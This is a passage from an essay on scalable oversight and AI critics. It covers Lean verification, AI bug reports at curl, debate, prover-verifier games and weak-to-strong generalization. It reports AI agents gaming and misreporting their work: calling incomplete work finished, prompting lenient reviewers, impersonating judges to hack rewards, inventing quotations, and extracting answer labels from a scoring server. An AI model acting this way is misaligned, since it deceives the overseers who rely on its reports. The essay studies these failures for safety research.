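Lean checks each step of a proof written in it, so nobody has to judge a claim that a step doesn't follow. But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

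Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but no proof of it would pass. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because a proof can pass while establishing less than its readers think. Readers can also assume too much when the code is exactly what its makers intended. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

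Checking a statement can be a lot of work. Axiom's formal statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. At 100 lines an hour, an expert would need 56 hours to read them and more than 200 working years to read the whole formalization. Lean therefore reduces an impossible reading task to a tedious one, but somebody still has to read the definitions. In November 2026, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the exceptional groups.

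The author considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and no proof could pass. This reasoning protects less against definitions that are too broad. In the extreme case, if a definition let every group onto the list, proving the list complete would be trivial.

Critics can overlook definitions too. In September 2026 a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described receiving a paper that refuted a lemma in one of his team's articles. He suspected that the sender had used AI. The counterexample was right, but the article's main theorem didn't need the lemma. The critic, and apparently the article's referee, had missed a more basic error, an incorrect description of a key definition that all the later results used. The mathematician could confirm both errors, so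 neither is an example of the ceiling.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written one. The mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem stated in Lean. But if a critic says that a step in the written proof is wrong, the Lean proof can't refute the claim, and a person has to examine that step.

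Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result includes the worst cases. Mathematicians routinely resolve the ambiguities in ordinary papers, so people may still be able to check a particular translation.

### Demonstrations of security flaws

In software security, the closest equivalent to a counterexample is a working demonstration of the flaw, such as the requests that expose a forbidden file in the file server example. A maintainer can run the demonstration on an isolated machine without trusting the person who reported the flaw.

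When a report includes no demonstration, the maintainer has to follow its argument through the code. A false report can take longer to settle than a true one, because the maintainer can stop after finding the vulnerability but has to look everywhere before concluding there isn't one.

Like Lean, a demonstration leaves a question for people to settle. It proves that something happens, but many real bugs are not vulnerabilities, so people have to decide whether the behavior violates one of the software's guarantees and whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

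### What happened at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data. Its code runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. For seven years, curl paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. The scheme led to 81 discoveries and paid out more than $90,000. But low-quality AI-written reports were overwhelming the small team, a problem that Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, called "death by a thousand slops". By early 2026, the project had closed the scheme because of these reports.

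The scheme had an incentive problem because a reporter with an AI tool could produce a plausible report in minutes and lost almost nothing if it was wrong, while the maintainers had to investigate it. Some AI reports were still valuable. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a February 2026 talk in which Stenberg described both the flood of poor reports and real flaws that AI had found after other tools missed them.

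The reports then improved quickly. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that worthless reports were no longer a problem after the project changed its reporting system in March. Almost every report now involved AI, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, which at least matched the share in 2024, before AI reports became common. More of the remaining reports also identified ordinary bugs. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models improved in the same months, so the figures don't show which change mattered more.

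Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. If about 16% are real vulnerabilities, the team has to handle roughly five other reports for each real one. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg described the reports as "typically very detailed and long" and wrote that he was working more than ever before. Every true report also creates work, because someone has to write, test and release a fix.

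Stenberg's account of 45 AI findings from 2026 gives a verdict on each one. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported a second batch of findings from an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, who spent a week examining curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models.

| Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 45 AI findings | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 the reverse of the truth |
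| 22 from the Trail of Bits review | 1 by 12 June | 21 not confirmed as vulnerabilities by then |

In the first batch, 41 of the 45 findings identified real flaws, but only five were security vulnerabilities. The critic was 91% accurate if any bug counts, but 11% accurate if only vulnerabilities count. Much of the maintainers' work was therefore deciding how much a real flaw mattered, and they lowered the severity of one finding from medium to low.

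The last finding in that row shows the danger of accepting a critique without checking it. Stenberg explained that the code was already correct and that the recommended method was inferior and would have introduced the vulnerability described in the finding. Requiring a demonstration would have stopped this report, because there was no vulnerability to exploit. But it would also block true reports of flaws that are hard to trigger on demand, such as the timing flaw in the file server example.

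Reports of real vulnerabilities in curl have continued. After Stenberg announced in May that Anthropic's Mythos model had found one, other researchers started looking, and a later release fixed a record 18, according to AISLE. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the October release would fix 22. The project moved that release up by a few weeks because one report had revealed a "rather significant flaw".

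The maintainers reached an initial verdict on all 45 findings in the first batch, which suggests that they lacked time rather than the ability to assess the claims. But the counts would probably look similar if a few claims were true and the maintainers couldn't confirm them. A maintainer who can't reproduce a problem may reasonably reject the report, which then counts as a false alarm. The share of confirmed reports is therefore a minimum estimate of the share that are true.

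### When reviewers rely on a visible match

AI reviewers can also miss flaws that a simple test would confirm. *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a study by the small software firm assay, tested AI agents on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The experimenters took a finished refactor, removed one check from the new code and gave the code to an agent, along with a log of the session that had supposedly produced it. A hidden test failed unless the agent put the check back.

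When the refactor had only moved code, agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. When it had rewritten 2,782 lines, they restored it in only 8 of 74 sessions, and they often declared the work complete. Length may not be the main reason, because agents succeeded in all 11 sessions with another rewrite, which kept each old check as one matching rule. They may have been comparing the old and new code line by line, which works only when each old check has an obvious counterpart, but the study didn't isolate this factor.

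A test could confirm the flaw in seconds, so these failures came from not finding it. An AI review that reports no flaws is therefore weak evidence that rewritten code is sound.

### Work that is hard to check

Much valuable work has no test suite or proof checker. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes using AI agents on large, loosely specified projects. The agents often skipped the harder parts, cheated, or described incomplete work as finished. When reproducing a published experiment, for example, an agent often left out substantial parts without saying so.

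Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped in straightforward cases. In harder ones, the reviewer sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when the researcher had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. AI reviewers also often accepted the agents' excuses, such as calling a missing part "future work" or citing a deadline that didn't exist. When agents set up their own reviewers, they sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews.

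The reviewers' scores could be "surprisingly poorly correlated with actual progress", partly because attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better. This makes it risky to select results by score. Suppose a developer runs an agent ten times and keeps the highest-rated result. If two attempts cheated and produced the most impressive write-ups, the developer keeps a dishonest result even though the other eight were honest.

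Many of these flaws were easy to confirm. When the researcher asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. But the reviewers relied too much on the agent's description, so their verdicts were not independent of the work they were judging.

The essay draws mostly on one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks. Its author gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and software can't check the result. A reviewer's objection would also be hardest to settle on those tasks.

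### Flaw claims in peer review

Peer reviewers often have to make flaw claims of this kind. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common criteria for judging papers by whether reliable evidence exists when editors decide. The table adds an example of a flaw claim for each group.

| Evidence at the time of decision | Criteria | Example of a flaw claim |
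|---|---|---|
| Relatively reliable | Complete reporting | The paper doesn't give its sample size |
| Limited | Technical correctness, methods, coverage of earlier work, reproducibility, ethics | The analysis ignores an important variable |
| Unavailable | Novelty, importance, fit with the journal or conference, clarity | The result doesn't matter |

Only complete reporting is in the first group. Even there, AI critics can miss flaws, since all seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. The last group is more varied than it appears in the table. A reviewer can sometimes prove that a result isn't new by producing an earlier paper with the same result, but no document could prove that a result is unimportant.

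Wang and colleagues expect stronger models to fix many of the factual errors in AI reviews. They doubt this will make AI a reliable judge of papers, because developers train and test AI reviewers on human reviews that nobody has shown to be correct. A model can learn to predict when reviewers will call a paper unimportant without learning to judge whether the paper is important.

They propose limiting the effect of unsupported critiques. The reviewer who finds a fault should not also recommend rejecting the paper because of it, and a second evaluator should first check whether the evidence supports the criticism. This would give editors some protection against invented flaws. But a second evaluator can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet, and conferences are already short of expert reviewers.

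In all these fields, the effect of a flaw claim depends heavily on how easily people can check it without relying on the critic's word. One counterexample led mathematicians to replace a forty-year-old proof, although the critic was a machine with no standing in the field. Editors have no comparable check for a claim that a paper is unimportant, so they must judge it largely by how much they trust the reviewer. AI critics can therefore make work much more reliable where flaws are easy to check, while leaving other flaws in place.

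## Proposals that break a flaw claim into checkable parts

When no test or proof checker can settle a flaw claim, researchers have tried giving the person who makes the final decision a smaller question. That question may be about a helper's report, a criticism of the criticism, one disputed step, or a solution that a model has written to be easy to check. This helps only if the smaller question is easier than the original one and its answer still settles the original.

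### Training helpers one at a time

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in 2018. Developers train simple assistants on human ratings, use them to help people rate a more capable model, and then use that model to help people rate work on even harder tasks. For the file server, people might train one assistant to write test cases and another to summarise what each module does. They can rate both kinds of work directly, then use the two assistants to help them rate whole file servers.

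The experiments with AI critics support only one round of this process, on work that people could check. The ceiling still applies when a flaw belongs to no single part. If the server leaks files only when several modules interact, the leak will not appear in any module's summary, even if every summary is accurate. Mistakes in rating one assistant also distort every later rating that relies on that assistant.

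### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that evaluating something is easier than producing it. A critique is also something produced, so judging a critique should be easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique should be easier still. The paper compares this to managers who review their subordinates' assessments instead of the underlying details.

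They first tested it on people alone. Thirty-two graduates worked on exam questions in five subjects, with 64 questions per subject and up to 20 minutes per question. At the first level, a participant saw two other people's answers with their working and wrote a critique that gave their own reasoned answer. At the second level, a participant also saw two of those critiques, and so on. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66.3% for unaided answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at the first, second and third levels. On English reading, it rose from 49.1% to 67.2%, while the average time fell from about 18 minutes to 14.

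Each level draws on more people's work, so we should expect some improvement. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared second-level critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort. The critiques beat votes among unaided answers in all five subjects, by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points. They led votes among first-level critiques by 4.0 points in mathematics, 2.6 in visual reasoning, and one point or less in the other three subjects. One question is worth 1.6 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first round of criticism.

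In the second experiment, the same people judged the work of two Qwen models on questions that the models answered better than they did.

| Questions and model | People alone | Judging the model's answers | Judging its critiques | Judging its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
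| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Accuracy fell at the deepest level in three of the four rows, and at the second-deepest level in the fourth. Each drop was only a few questions, so the results don't show that deeper levels reduce accuracy, but they give little support to the claim that each level is easier than the last.

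People were more accurate than the model outputs they were judging in ten of twelve comparisons, but they could have achieved this just by deferring to the model whenever they didn't know the answer. That strategy may also explain the MMLU results. With the larger model's mathematics answers, deferring would give a score of about 72%, while the participants scored 69%.

Models judging models did worse. For most of those tested, critiques at any level barely improved on the first answers, if at all. When both answers it received were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer less than 2% of the time at all three levels. These are old, small models, and current ones would surely do better. But the result points to a weakness in the method. When every level shares an error, there is no disagreement to alert the judge.

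None of this tests the ceiling. The participants answered exam questions instead of judging flaw claims, and people with degrees could probably confirm most mistakes in a school mathematics solution once someone pointed them out. For a claim they couldn't confirm, an extra level of critique may not help. Suppose a critic says that a drug's by-product builds up in the liver, and a second critic replies that the first has overestimated how fast. Judging the reply takes the same knowledge of biology as judging the original claim.

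### Debate and consultancy

Debate is supposed to prevent this by making the two sides narrow their dispute. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues, with no opponent, for an answer that is correct half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. In the experiments Michael describes, the question is about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read, and the debaters can show the judge certified quotations from it.

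Early debate experiments with one or two short turns did not make judges more accurate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But in consultancy, according to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so were wrong more often.

Suppose a weak consultant is right in half of all cases, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The judge is then correct in 80% of the first cases and 60% of the second, or 70% overall. If a stronger consultant raises those rates to 95% and 75%, the judge's accuracy falls to 60%, even though the consultant is also better at arguing for the truth.

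The consultancy baseline is somewhat unfair because it forces a model to defend answers it would not have given. Later researchers added "open" consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. But a policy trained on human approval also argues for its answers without an opponent, and its mistakes are answers it chose itself.

### Whether judges lacked information or understanding

A judge who hasn't read the story lacks information, and one accurate quotation that they understand at once may settle the question. At the ceiling, the judge has the evidence but can't tell what it means, so only experiments in which judges lack understanding are relevant to the problem.

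Those experiments have gone less well. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from retrieving evidence. They also describe a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others that used weak models as judges. In mathematics, coding and logic, debate had only a small advantage over consultancy. Carro and colleagues note that it also did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

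There is even less evidence from human judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions a project with "mostly negative findings" in which models debated about code before judges who had never programmed. It also cites a 2019 suggestion that debate improves a person's judgment only above some minimum level of competence. If so, debate would help least where the gap between judge and policy is widest.

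The human participants in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues lacked facts more than concepts. One debate, for example, was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Both possibilities are easy to understand. In the pooled data, 61% of participants' verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident, so relying on them would leave most disputes open. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single advocate, could mislead even capable AI judges. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

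Elasky and colleagues gave their AI judges the full problem and the proposed answer, so the judges lacked skill rather than information. Removing every speech after the opening statements hardly changed the results. In the three pairings where a critic had helped, the judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time.

I find this the most telling result for the theory of debate, but it needs care.

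The PSPACE result depends on many rounds that narrow a dispute, but in this experiment all the measurable benefit came from one critique. Code and visual puzzles may not need more, because a failing input or a mismatched square is quick to check. The experiment therefore supports critiques of confirmable flaws but provides little evidence about flaws that would take several rounds to expose.

The tone of the exchange can also matter. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step and present what they agreed on. For one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did worse with the two stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. Weak judges may find an agreed account easier to follow than a debate. But they also no longer see disagreement that could warn them of an error, which is a serious drawback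 if the two models share a mistake.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the model being overseen. At a given gap, debate did best of the four games tested, but in all four the overseer succeeded less often as the other model grew stronger.

### Training models to debate

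Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, but until recently few researchers had trained models with it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the gain described in their title, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but their judges lacked information about a story.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems that the judge could see in full. The judge was a small Gemini model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. One larger model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, and the judge's verdicts determined its reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

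Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained such remarks. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. A model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%.

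This is the best evidence so far that debate can help an unskilled judge. However, the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because in early runs the critic learned to write at length and the judge, which favoured long critiques, sided with it on almost every problem. They acknowledge that the limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly, and a deep flaw is likely to need the longest explanation.

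Taking away the judge's private reasoning weakened it, and the critic began to bluff and invent quotations from the solution. Letting the policy reply made the verdicts more reliable again.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw similar behaviour with smaller models. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The policy's accuracy still rose, perhaps because correct solutions kept a better chance of being accepted than wrong ones, which would be enough to train on.

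Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to testing for the ceiling. They used the correct answers to train critics with two different rewards. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to do it well, but a critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. So the model learned to identify wrong solutions much faster than it learned to convince the judge. The ceiling would produce such a gap, but so would a judge that rarely changes its verdict or judges inconsistently, and the researchers did not determine the cause. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right, which can be harder than confirming that a step is wrong.

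### Solutions written to be checked

A different approach changes the policy's output so that flaws are easier to see. In a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021 for yes-or-no questions, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied it to school mathematics in 2024. Training goes in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, studies solutions to problems with known answers and learns to predict which are correct.
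2. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier trains again, with the new solutions included, and the next round begins.

The sneaky prover keeps producing arguments that fool the verifier, and the verifier learns to resist them. Ideally, training ends with a style of solution in which correct answers convince the verifier and no wrong answer can. Kirchner and colleagues also tested people under time pressure. As the models' training went on, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's.

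The clearer solutions were correct less often. The prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax, a form of alignment tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites the solution for the verifier but must keep the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%. They suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing. The solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations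 easier to check.

Clear layout is not enough by itself. Kenton and colleagues asked their policy to write numbered steps of limited length so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps, and then fell faster.

Prover-verifier games also need problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from those answers and the provers' rewards depend on them. For work that nobody can grade, developers would have to hope that the clear style carries over. A translator could also mislead without changing the answer. If the solver's reasoning can't be explained briefly, the translator's short argument may not reflect it, and a judge who checks that argument may not be checking the solver's reasoning.

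### Whether every deep flaw has checkable parts

Debate can work if it can, as Wells and colleagues put it, "decompose and recurse down to claims" that a person can evaluate directly. The other proposals have a similar requirement.

This assumption holds best for proofs. An invalid proof, written out in full, contains a step that doesn't follow, and a reader can check that step without understanding the rest. Deeper mathematics makes the proof longer but doesn't make individual steps harder to check.

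Games work nearly as well. Suppose the policy claims that a chess move wins for White, and the critic disagrees. The two can play on from that position until one is checkmated. A judge who knows only the rules can see who won without understanding why the move was good or bad. If both sides play perfectly, that one game settles the claim.

Some less formal kinds of work also contain flaws of this sort. Elasky and colleagues mention a scientific proposal with a hidden causal assumption and an experiment with a confound, a second factor that could explain its result. Once a critic names the confound, a careful reader may be able to confirm it even if they cannot assess the whole project. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could turn vague judgments into objections to specific parts of the work, but say that their experiments do not establish that it can.

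The strongest argument against the assumption comes from judgments that rest on broad experience. Suppose a critic has learned from millions of medical records that a new drug is likely to be harmful. Its evidence is 1,000 independent clues, none of them decisive, each of which multiplies the odds of harm by 1.005. Together they multiply the odds by about 146, which raises the risk from 1% to 60%.

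The critic can break the claim into parts by listing every clue, but each clue is harder to confirm than the whole claim. To show that a clue found in about half of all drugs is related to outcomes, the judge would need to compare more than 600,000 drugs with known outcomes, and there are nowhere near that many. This is not an obfuscated argument, since a few false clues would barely change the conclusion and nobody is hiding a broken step. Prover-estimator debate would not help either, because it ends with the judge assessing a single clue.

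Real expertise probably lies between the chess game and the thousand clues. An experienced doctor's suspicion may turn out to rest on two or three signs that a colleague can check, and a critic that looks for such signs could make many seemingly holistic judgments confirmable. Training would then remove the flaws that have checkable signs and leave the rest. For those, the judge could still compare the critic's overall forecasts with what happened to older drugs, but this would only measure how reliable the critic has been, without testing its argument.

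## Proposals that do without human confirmation

Some claims about flaws have no parts that a judge can check. Developers could still reject any output whose support the judge can't check, or train a critic on flaws people can confirm and trust it on the ones they can't. They could also look for signs of a flaw inside the model, or decline to build a policy whose work people can't follow.

### Shifting the burden of proof

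In most of the methods described so far, an output passes unless the critic shows a flaw. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* would instead require the policy to show that its output is sound, as in Leike's example of the unexplained "intuition" about a prime number. The critic only has to point out that support is missing, which the judge can confirm by looking at the output, and the developers then discard it.

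This protects against hidden flaws because nobody has to confirm them. A flawed output gets through only if it comes with false support that convinces the judge. The drawback is that sound outputs now need support that the judge can check, and some don't have any.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are flawed. If a critic pointed out the flaws, the judge could confirm 70 of them. Of the 900 sound programs, 600 come with support that the judge can check. Five of the flawed programs come with false support that fools the judge.

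| Rule | Sound programs kept | Flawed programs kept | Programs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard if the critic proves a flaw | 900 | 30 | 70 |
| Discard unless the policy proves soundness | 600 | 5 | 395 |

The stricter rule rejects 325 more programs, 25 of which are flawed. If a programmer needs 20 hours to write a sound replacement for each, that adds 6,500 hours of work, or 260 for each additional flawed program rejected. This extra work, known as the alignment tax, may be justified for a bank's security software, but hardly for a script that renames photos.

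Leike accepts that the tax could be substantial, because the replacement code may be much less efficient and people may have to do some tasks themselves. He argues that it matters less for alignment research, since an automated researcher doesn't compete in a market against less carefully supervised ones. A company that sells coding agents does compete in a market, and it would struggle to keep customers if it discarded 40% of the work. Even in research, the tax would slow down a developer that is racing its rivals.

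### What counts as missing support

A judge can easily confirm that support is missing when the policy offers none. A judge who gets lost in an argument can also truthfully say so and reject the output. Judges have more difficulty when the support looks complete.

Suppose the policy submits twelve studies to show that a drug is safe, and the critic objects that none of them measured a certain by-product in the liver. The judge can confirm the omission by reading the studies. But a judge who doesn't know enough biology to tell whether the studies needed to measure the by-product can't confirm that the omission is a flaw, so the ceiling still applies. Treating every omission as fatal doesn't help, because a critic can always name something that nobody measured, and no drug would pass.

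The support can also mislead even when every part of it is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, discusses safety assessments that combine many experiments on a new model. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. All five miss it about 0.03% of the time if they fail independently, but 20% of the time if they share the same blind spot. A critic may rightly object that the tests overlap, but the judge may be unable to tell by how much.

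### Predicting what people could confirm

A critic could instead learn from flaws that people can check and then report others. Saunders and colleagues suggested a cautious form of this when discussing their example of a security vulnerability that no human knows about. They had trained their model to predict whether a person would find a critique of an answer valid and helpful. Developers could use these predictions to reward the critic for reporting kinds of flaws that nobody had labelled.

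The method could extend human judgment to critiques that nobody has time to read, but it doesn't raise the ceiling, because if people couldn't confirm a flaw, an accurate model would predict that they wouldn't confirm it. Saunders and colleagues called this discussion highly speculative. In a related test, they had the model choose between an honest and a misleading summary by writing critiques of both and predicting how helpful people would find them. This worked less well than having the model estimate directly whether each summary was flawed, no matter how many critiques it wrote.

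To get past the ceiling, the critic has to learn what makes a flaw real instead of what makes people confirm it. Correctly labelled examples are equally consistent with both. The same ambiguity makes it hard to elicit latent knowledge.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

There is some evidence that models can learn more than their supervisors know. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

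PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the strong model trained on correct answers 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only imitated its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues used 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The median PGR on these tasks was about 0.25 with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. Burns and colleagues raised it to nearly 0.8 by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. But on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the task most like judging critiques, the PGR was usually only about 0.1.

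The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during training. The researchers needed the correct answers to find the best point to stop, and nobody has those for a flaw that humans cannot confirm.

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment may be too easy. A strong model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes. Its training data also includes human-level work on tasks like those in the experiment, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to bring out.

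Researchers still disagree about why students surpass their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations, including that the student has greater capacity and that it stops training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to learn which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. It warns that confident wrong labels can derail the student when new tasks differ from the old ones. This could be a problem for AI critiques, because flaws that humans can't confirm may well differ from those they can.

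### Automated researchers with a score to raise

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2026, reports much better results, which AI agents produced. The task was to use a small Qwen model to supervise a larger one in judging which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, one of which trained the larger model to write critiques for the smaller one, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

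The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, with PGRs of 0.94 and 0.47, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough.

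These results show that agents can quickly improve a method when they have a reliable score to raise. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that knew the correct answers and returned the PGR. They still found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On the coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but they would have no such server for flaws that nobody can confirm, and they would be much less likely to notice that a method had failed.

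Leike had warned in 2022 that developers who rely mainly on generalization are "flying blind", because they cannot know whether it is still working. He was comfortable with a reward model that learns from a random sample of tasks and then scores the others, since people could have checked any of them. But flaws that people cannot confirm never appear in such a sample. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he called relying on weak-to-strong training where people cannot check the results a "leap of faith on generalization". He added that a superhuman model would probably know when people were taking that leap, which would make it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. He preferred to use weak-to-strong training as a check on other methods.

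Later work has not removed the worry. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that his colleagues had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with available labels don't benefit from reasoning. If so, researchers lack a good test for the tasks that matter most here.

### Signs of a flaw inside the model

A model may represent a flaw internally even if it doesn't mention the flaw in its critique. Researchers look for such knowledge with probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's internal activity into a score, such as how likely a statement is to be true. They can train a probe on statements known to be true or false, or they can look for a pattern that gives a statement and its denial opposite scores, which doesn't require known answers.

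Probes and related methods do well on many standard tests. In Anthropic's experiment, one method Claude discovered used a probe to decide which of the weak teacher's labels to trust, and reached a PGR of 0.93. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that a model finds logically consistent and mutually predictable, without looking at the model's internal activity. It reports that training on those labels could match or beat training on human ones.

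Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy. They tried probes and prompting methods on harder ones, using Llama 3.1 models:

- **Distracting features.** When a prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. On political statements, almost every method's labels matched the speaker's leaning better than they matched the truth, although the prompt asked about truth.
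- **Rare dangers.** The methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training almost entirely on safe ones. The best result came from a probe that had learned only from statements about which of two numbers is larger. In the larger model it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, but in the smaller model only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
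- **Questions without an answer.** The methods were about as confident about political value judgments as about mathematics.

The number probe's success is remarkable because its training had nothing to do with computer security. But nobody could have known from the number statements alone that it would work in one model and do poorly in the other. The researchers found out because they had the correct labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such labels, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

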